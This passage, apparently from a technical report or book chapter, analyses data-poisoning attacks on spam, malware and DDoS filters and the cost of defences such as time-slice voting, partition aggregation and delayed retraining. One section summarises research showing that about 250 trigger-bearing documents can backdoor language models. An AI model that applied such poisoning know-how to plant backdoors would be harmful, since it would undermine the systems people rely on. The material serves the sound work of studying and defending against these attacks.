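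High accuracy on a public dataset is weak evidence that a filter would withstand any of these attacks. In their survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often report detection rates of 99 per cent for their models, yet DDoS attacks remain very effective in practice. They attribute this gap to models that fit the existing datasets too closely.

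Randomly flipping labels in such a dataset would not be a realistic poisoning test either, because N-over-D has no labels to flip during an attack. With IXP Scrubber, a false label requires a blackhole, and the attacker would choose the most damaging traffic rather than a random sample.

Tests of evasion don't show whether a detector can be poisoned, even when the detector adapts. *IDSMorph* (2026) describes a detector that adjusts its own decision boundaries. Its performance fell by less than three points when attackers imitated legitimate traffic, including the way real users move between services. Those attackers were trying to resemble normal users, whereas MimicShift's success depended on what the filter learned from one minute to the next.

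None of the papers by Tann and Chang, Wichtlhuber et al. and Severi et al. documents a case in which someone poisoned a DDoS filter in service. Such a case could be hard to recognise. When legitimate visitors can't reach a website during a flood, the operator may blame the volume of traffic rather than the filter, unless someone checks which requests the filter dropped.

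## What the defences cost

Operators have to decide how much to spend on preventing poisoning even if they can't tell whether it is happening. A defence has ongoing drawbacks even if no attack comes. It may block legitimate mail, discard useful training examples, delay the next model or take up staff time. Barreno and colleagues assign a penalty to each verdict on each item, so an operator can compare a poisoned filter with an over-cautious one on the same scale. Their scheme leaves out computing and labour, which matter more than the extra errors for some defences.

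### How much poison a learner can tolerate

No defence can remove the risk completely if the attacker controls enough of the data. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε / (1 + ε) of the training examples. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that limit is just under 1 per cent of the examples.

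The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose that in one, messages about watches are spam and messages about loans are legitimate, and that in the other the reverse is true. In both, each topic makes up 1 per cent of its class, and all other mail is easy to classify. The filter learns from 10,100 messages labelled as spam, 100 of them from the attacker.

- If watches are spam, the 10,000 genuine spams include 100 about watches. The attacker adds 100 about loans.
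- If loans are spam, the genuine spams include 100 about loans. The attacker adds 100 about watches.

In both situations, the training spam contains 100 messages about watches, 100 about loans and 9,900 others. The attacker does the same to the legitimate mail, so the training set can't show which situation is real. The filter can let both kinds through and miss 1 per cent of spam, or block both and lose 1 per cent of legitimate mail. If it blocks only one kind and that is the wrong one, it makes both errors. An operator can therefore choose which error to accept, but can't guarantee that both stay below 1 per cent.

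This attacker chooses the contents and labels of the poisoned examples, has unlimited computing power, and knows the correct rule, the mix of genuine mail and the current state of the learner. The learner must also succeed whatever that mix is. Under these assumptions, the limit applies to any algorithm and almost any family of rules. More data doesn't help once the attacker reaches the limit. Just below it, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to

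ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit, and d measures how complex the rules are. Halving the gap quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

Random labelling mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy even when nearly half the labels are wrong, provided each label is wrong independently with the same probability. Users who occasionally press the wrong button are closer to this case than a spammer who chooses which messages to mislabel.

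The limit is the best that any learner could do, and real filters can do far worse. SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail when 1 per cent of its training messages came from the Usenet dictionary attack, even though every label was correct. However, Kearns and Li showed that a learner can keep its error rate below ε if the attacker's share of the training examples is below ε/4, or 0.25 per cent for a 1 per cent error rate. The learner needs a large enough sample and must find a rule that disagrees with nearly as few examples as possible. For some families of rules, finding such a rule could mean trying an impractical number of them.

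Learning from only one class makes matters worse. For conjunctions of n features, Kearns and Li proved that a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a share of less than

ε / (n − 1)

if it must succeed nearly every time. With 400 possible tokens and a 1 per cent error rate, that is about one example in 40,000. Polygraph's conjunction signatures, learned from suspicious flows alone, are an example. Examples of both classes are therefore worth collecting even when one class is expensive to label.

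### Does the number of poisoned examples matter more than the share?

Recent work on language models suggests that measuring poison as a share of the training data can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into ordinary text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise.

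The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

This is consistent with Kearns and Li, whose error rate is an average over ordinary inputs. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so a model with a backdoor can have a low average error rate. For the same reason, a guarantee about average error doesn't protect a malware classifier against backdoors.

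If the finding applied to malware classifiers, their large training sets would offer little protection. Jigsaw Puzzle needed about 100 poisoned apps in a training set of roughly 100,000, and the same number might then be enough in a training set of 100 million.

There are several reasons to doubt that they would be. The language models' trigger was a phrase that hardly ever appeared in clean text, so adding clean text didn't contradict what the models had learned about it. A malware trigger has to consist of features that a working program can have, and these often occur in other programs too. In the earlier example of a simple malware classifier, 1,000 harmless programs lowered the score of a rare pair of header settings from 0 to −6.2. If the training set is 100 times larger, the pair occurs naturally in about 200 files of each class instead of two. The same 1,000 programs then lower its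 score only to −1.8, and malware with other patterns adding up to +5 is still blocked. The attacker would need about 100,000 programs to get the original effect. If the pair never occurred naturally, a fixed number of programs could be enough.

The experiments on election email also suggest that the number is not constant, because the same attack messages were less effective against Bogofilter when its training set was larger.

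The attacker's control over labels also differs. The poisoned documents contained both the trigger and the gibberish that the model was supposed to produce after it, whereas someone who submits files to a malware collection can't choose the verdict. Clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, typically need more poisoned examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report on attacks and defences by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

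Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the additional clean data they are trained on. A naive Bayes filter or a fixed set of 100 decision trees doesn't grow in this way. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers fine-tuned a model of fixed size (a later stage of training), increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

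Operators keep retraining security filters. In one of the language-model tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. If a filter discards old data, the poison will eventually have no effect unless the attacker keeps supplying it.

### Voting by models from different hours

One way to clean unlabelled training data is to assume that any particular attack is brief. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), split a long recording of network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a small anomaly detector on each. The detectors then voted on every packet that might enter the final training set:

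score(P) = Σ wᵢLᵢ(P) / Σ wᵢ

Lᵢ is 1 if detector i classifies packet P as abnormal and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of the detector's vote. The system keeps the packet if its score is no higher than a threshold V.

Suppose there are 100 detectors with equal votes and V is 0.35. A nine-hour attack appears in three or four of the three-hour slices, so at least 96 detectors classify it as abnormal and the system discards it. To stay in the training set, the attack would have to look normal to at least 65 detectors. But the same rule also removes rare legitimate traffic. A monthly report that only ten detectors were trained on gets a score of 0.9 and is discarded, so the final detector may raise an alarm when the next report is due.

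Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of traffic to three servers, containing about four million packets. They used 300 hours to train the small detectors, 100 to build the cleaned model and 100 to test it. They tried two anomaly detectors, Anagram and Payl, which use different methods to learn which byte sequences are normal.

The last column below gives the number of additional false alarms for each additional attack packet caught, roughly estimated from the published rates and the number of packets.

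| Detector and server | Attack packets caught | Legitimate packets flagged | Extra false alarms per extra attack packet caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% | 2 |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% | 31 |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% | 0.2 |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% | 590 |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% | 2,000 |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% | None (false alarms fell) |

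Without cleaned training data, Anagram learned to treat the attacks as normal and missed them all. After cleaning, it caught every one, but with drawbacks that varied greatly between servers. The 100 per cent detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack packets came from only a few attacks on forum software. The detectors also recognised four worms that the researchers had injected.

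Whether thousands of false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending flagged packets to a "shadow" server, a closely monitored copy of the real one that checks whether a packet really causes an attack. If the shadow server takes O times as long as the real one and the detector flags a share f of legitimate traffic, the average response time is multiplied by

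1 + (O − 1)·f

The slower of the two monitoring systems in the paper has an O of 44. With Anagram on the www server, it would make the average response take about 15 per cent longer. (The paper gives a factor of 1.462, but its formula gives 1.146.) With Payl on the same server, the average response would take five and a half times as long. The faster system has an O of 1.2 and would add about 2 per cent to the average response time with Payl, but it monitors less.

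The method works only if the attack is brief. When the researchers put one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the cleaned model, Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29 and 38 per cent. They also warn that the assumption may not hold during a DDoS attack or while a worm is spreading. The gradual poisoning of the Abilene detector lasted weeks, so voting by time slices would probably have accepted much of it.

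Persistence helps an attacker less when the attack varies. Cretu and colleagues put 20 samples of self-altering attack code into each of the 100 slices and another 100 samples into the data for the cleaned model. The small detectors rejected all of the latter 100, because samples from one slice didn't make those from another look normal.

To deal with persistent attacks, the researchers let sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic. A site that has been poisoned for weeks can then remove the attack from its model if another site has recognised it. In the tests, this restored detection to 100 per cent. A quick method that deletes everything two models have in common took 14 to 26 seconds, but roughly doubled or tripled the false positive rate. A slower method that rechecks the original packets took 11 to 33 minutes and kept the false positive rate at 0.10 to 0.26 per cent.

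These tests assumed that only one of the three sites had been poisoned. A dishonest partner could cause false positives at another site by declaring its legitimate traffic abnormal. Cretu and colleagues left this problem for later work.

### A guarantee from splitting the data

Time slices offer no guarantee, because the attacker can choose when to send the poison. The defender can get a guarantee by dividing the training set into separate groups, using a fixed rule based only on each item's contents. A model is trained on each group, and the models vote on new items. Vassilev and colleagues list two methods that work by splitting the data, Deep Partition Aggregation and Deep Finite Aggregation.

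Suppose a company splits 600,000 files into 1,000 groups of about 600 and trains one model on each group. When it scans a new file, 900 models vote "malicious" and 100 vote "harmless". Each file that an attacker adds to the training set joins one group and can change only one model's vote. Each vote that switches to "harmless" reduces the lead of 800 by two.

| Files added by the attacker | Worst possible vote | Verdict |
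|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 to 100 | Malicious |
| 100 | 800 to 200 | Malicious |
| 399 | 501 to 499 | Malicious |
| 400 | 500 to 500 | No longer guaranteed |

The company can therefore guarantee that adding 399 files won't change this verdict, whatever they contain, without identifying them or guessing how the attack works. A verdict that wins by only 520 votes to 480 is protected against just 19 added files. The guarantee also covers changed labels, as long as the rule that assigns files to groups ignores the label. But one copied antivirus verdict can mislabel many files, and each mislabelled file counts towards the limit.

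The guarantee does not ensure that the verdict would have been right without poison. It also no longer holds if the models share anything learned from the whole training set, such as a list of the most useful features, because one added file could then affect all of them.

The main price is accuracy, since each model sees very little data. Even a unanimous vote protects against fewer poisoned files than half the number of models. With n files per group, the guarantee can therefore never cover a share of more than

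1 / (2n)

Severi and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of a training set of this size, or 6,000 files. To guarantee that this many poisoned files could not change a verdict, a company would need more than 12,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 files. Real malware is too varied for a model to learn much from 50 files. For an attack that poisons 0.1 per cent of the set, the limit is 500 files per model.

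The guarantee is more useful for large training sets if attackers need to poison a fixed number of files rather than a fixed share. A company with 100 million files could train 10,000 models on 10,000 files each. If those models voted 9,000 to 1,000, poisoning up to 3,999 files could not change the result. The guarantee would cover an attack that needs 250 files, but not one that needs a million.

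Training needn't take much more computing in total, because each file is used only once. Scanning does take much more, because every new file needs 10,000 verdicts instead of one. The extra computing could be acceptable for a laboratory that examines suspicious files in batches, but hardly for a scanner on a customer's laptop.

### Retraining later or less often

An operator can also wait before using new data, which leaves time for someone to correct wrong labels but doesn't help against clean-label poisoning.

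Retraining less often slows gradual attacks that need several new models, each a little more permissive than the last. One attack schedule against the Abilene detector used three weekly updates, and would take three months if the operator retrained monthly. But a training set with 1 per cent dictionary messages does the same damage whether the operator retrains monthly or daily. With monthly retraining, a poisoned model also stays in service longer unless the operator notices and goes back to an earlier one.

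In both cases, the filter knows less about current attacks. If a share s of today's malware is newer than the training data, and the model catches a share a of familiar malware but only b of the new, the detection rate falls by

s·(a − b)

For illustration, suppose half the malware customers encounter belongs to families that appeared in the past 90 days, and older families fade at the same steady rate. Suppose also that the model catches 95 per cent of familiar malware and 60 per cent of unfamiliar malware.

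| Policy | Malware newer than the training data | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain daily, use new files at once | under 1% | about 95% |
| Retrain daily, wait 7 days before using a file | 5% | 93% |
| Retrain every 30 days, use new files at once | 11% on average | 91% |
| Retrain daily, wait 30 days before using a file | 21% | 88% |

Under these assumptions, waiting 30 days causes about twice the loss of retraining every 30 days, because with monthly retraining the data is 15 days old on average. The actual loss depends on how quickly attacks change and how well the model recognises new ones. DDoS traffic seems to change fast, since IXP Scrubber soon became outdated when it learned from only one day's traffic.

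A company could reduce the loss by writing narrow signatures for new threats until it has reliable labels to train the learned model. This brings back some of the manual work that the model was meant to replace.

### What NIST recommends and concedes

For poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall, Vassilev and colleagues recommend monitoring the usual performance figures, cleaning the training data, and using training methods that limit the influence of unusual examples. They also recommend two ordinary security measures, restricting who can change the data and recording where it came from in a way that reveals later tampering. An operator can't tell from these records whether a correctly recorded file from an outsider is poisoned, but can use them to help remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile.

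The report expresses much less confidence about targeted attacks, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". It cites a proof that no defence can always prevent attacks on a subgroup of the data, such as all mail from one company. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model, offers some protection but may make the model less accurate.

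Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor defences that reconstruct the trigger, inspect or repair the trained model, or trace a known error back to the training examples responsible. They concede that most of these were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and that some methods for cleaning training data have already failed on malware. Cleaning works better when the attacker has poisoned a lot of the data, so an attacker who poisons less is harder to detect but succeeds less often.

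Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If hundreds of harmless programs share an unusual combination of header settings, a model is right to learn it. A defender therefore has to assume, for example, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data or that the attacker controls less than 2 per cent of it. Attackers who know the assumption can try to violate it.

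The report's guidance is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It says that industry has begun to give poisoning more attention, but that such attacks are difficult to carry out in the real world because they require some control over training. Its documented cases include the attempts against Gmail and the altered ransomware on VirusTotal. It says the Gmail attackers sent millions of emails so that they could later send malicious ones undetected, whereas Bursztein's account from Google describes false "not spam" reports.

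### The defences side by side

The figures below come from different experiments, so they indicate what kind of price an operator pays rather than which defence is cheapest.

| Defence | Attack stopped | Attack missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting training mail that causes errors (RONI) | Dictionary attacks | Focused attacks on mail that hasn't arrived yet | About 3% of harmless training mail rejected; training took about 100 times as long |
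| Trusting reporters with a good record | False votes from new accounts | Votes from hijacked accounts with a good record | At the strictest setting, a 22-day wait and over a fifth of honest users excluded |
| Signatures based on watching the exploit run | Red herrings, decoy flows and allergy attacks | Worms that don't reach the monitored machine in time | A much slower server, which must run the vulnerable software |
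| Robust PCA | Occasional large bursts of traffic | Additions to about half of the measurements; some slow attacks | Slightly lower accuracy on clean traffic |
| Isolation Forest on the most important features | Backdoors with rare values | Backdoors that copy common combinations | 4–5% of harmless training files removed |
| Voting by time slices | Brief attacks | Attacks present in most slices | More false positives in five of six tests; 400 hours of traffic before the first cleaned model |
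| Exchanging models of abnormal traffic | Long attacks on one site | Attacks on all sites; dishonest partners | Up to 33 minutes of computing, or two to three times as many false positives |
| Voting by separate groups of data | Any poisoning below the guaranteed number | Larger attacks; errors the models would make anyway | Little training data per model; a verdict from every model for each item |
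| Waiting before training | False labels that someone corrects in time | Clean-label poisoning | No learning from the newest attacks |
| Comparing each new model with the last | Sudden changes in verdicts | Delayed backdoors | Staff time to investigate changes; later releases |
| Manual checking | Wrong labels and conspicuous attack messages | Poison that looks ordinary | About 3,750 people for 360,000 files a day at five minutes each |

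An operator can combine several of these defences, but their drawbacks add up. If two cleaning methods each discard 5 per cent of the harmless files and make their mistakes independently, together they discard nearly 10 per cent. Both methods look for unusual files, so they are also likely to discard the same kind. New software from small companies may then disappear from the training set almost entirely, and the finished classifier may block it.

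For this reason, setting suspect examples aside can be better than deleting them. An analyst can check a sample, and the operator can restore the legitimate ones before the next round of training. In the tests where Isolation Forest found all 6,000 poisoned files, it also flagged 11,000 to 16,000 harmless ones. At five minutes per file, one person working eight-hour days would need about nine months to a year to check everything it flagged.
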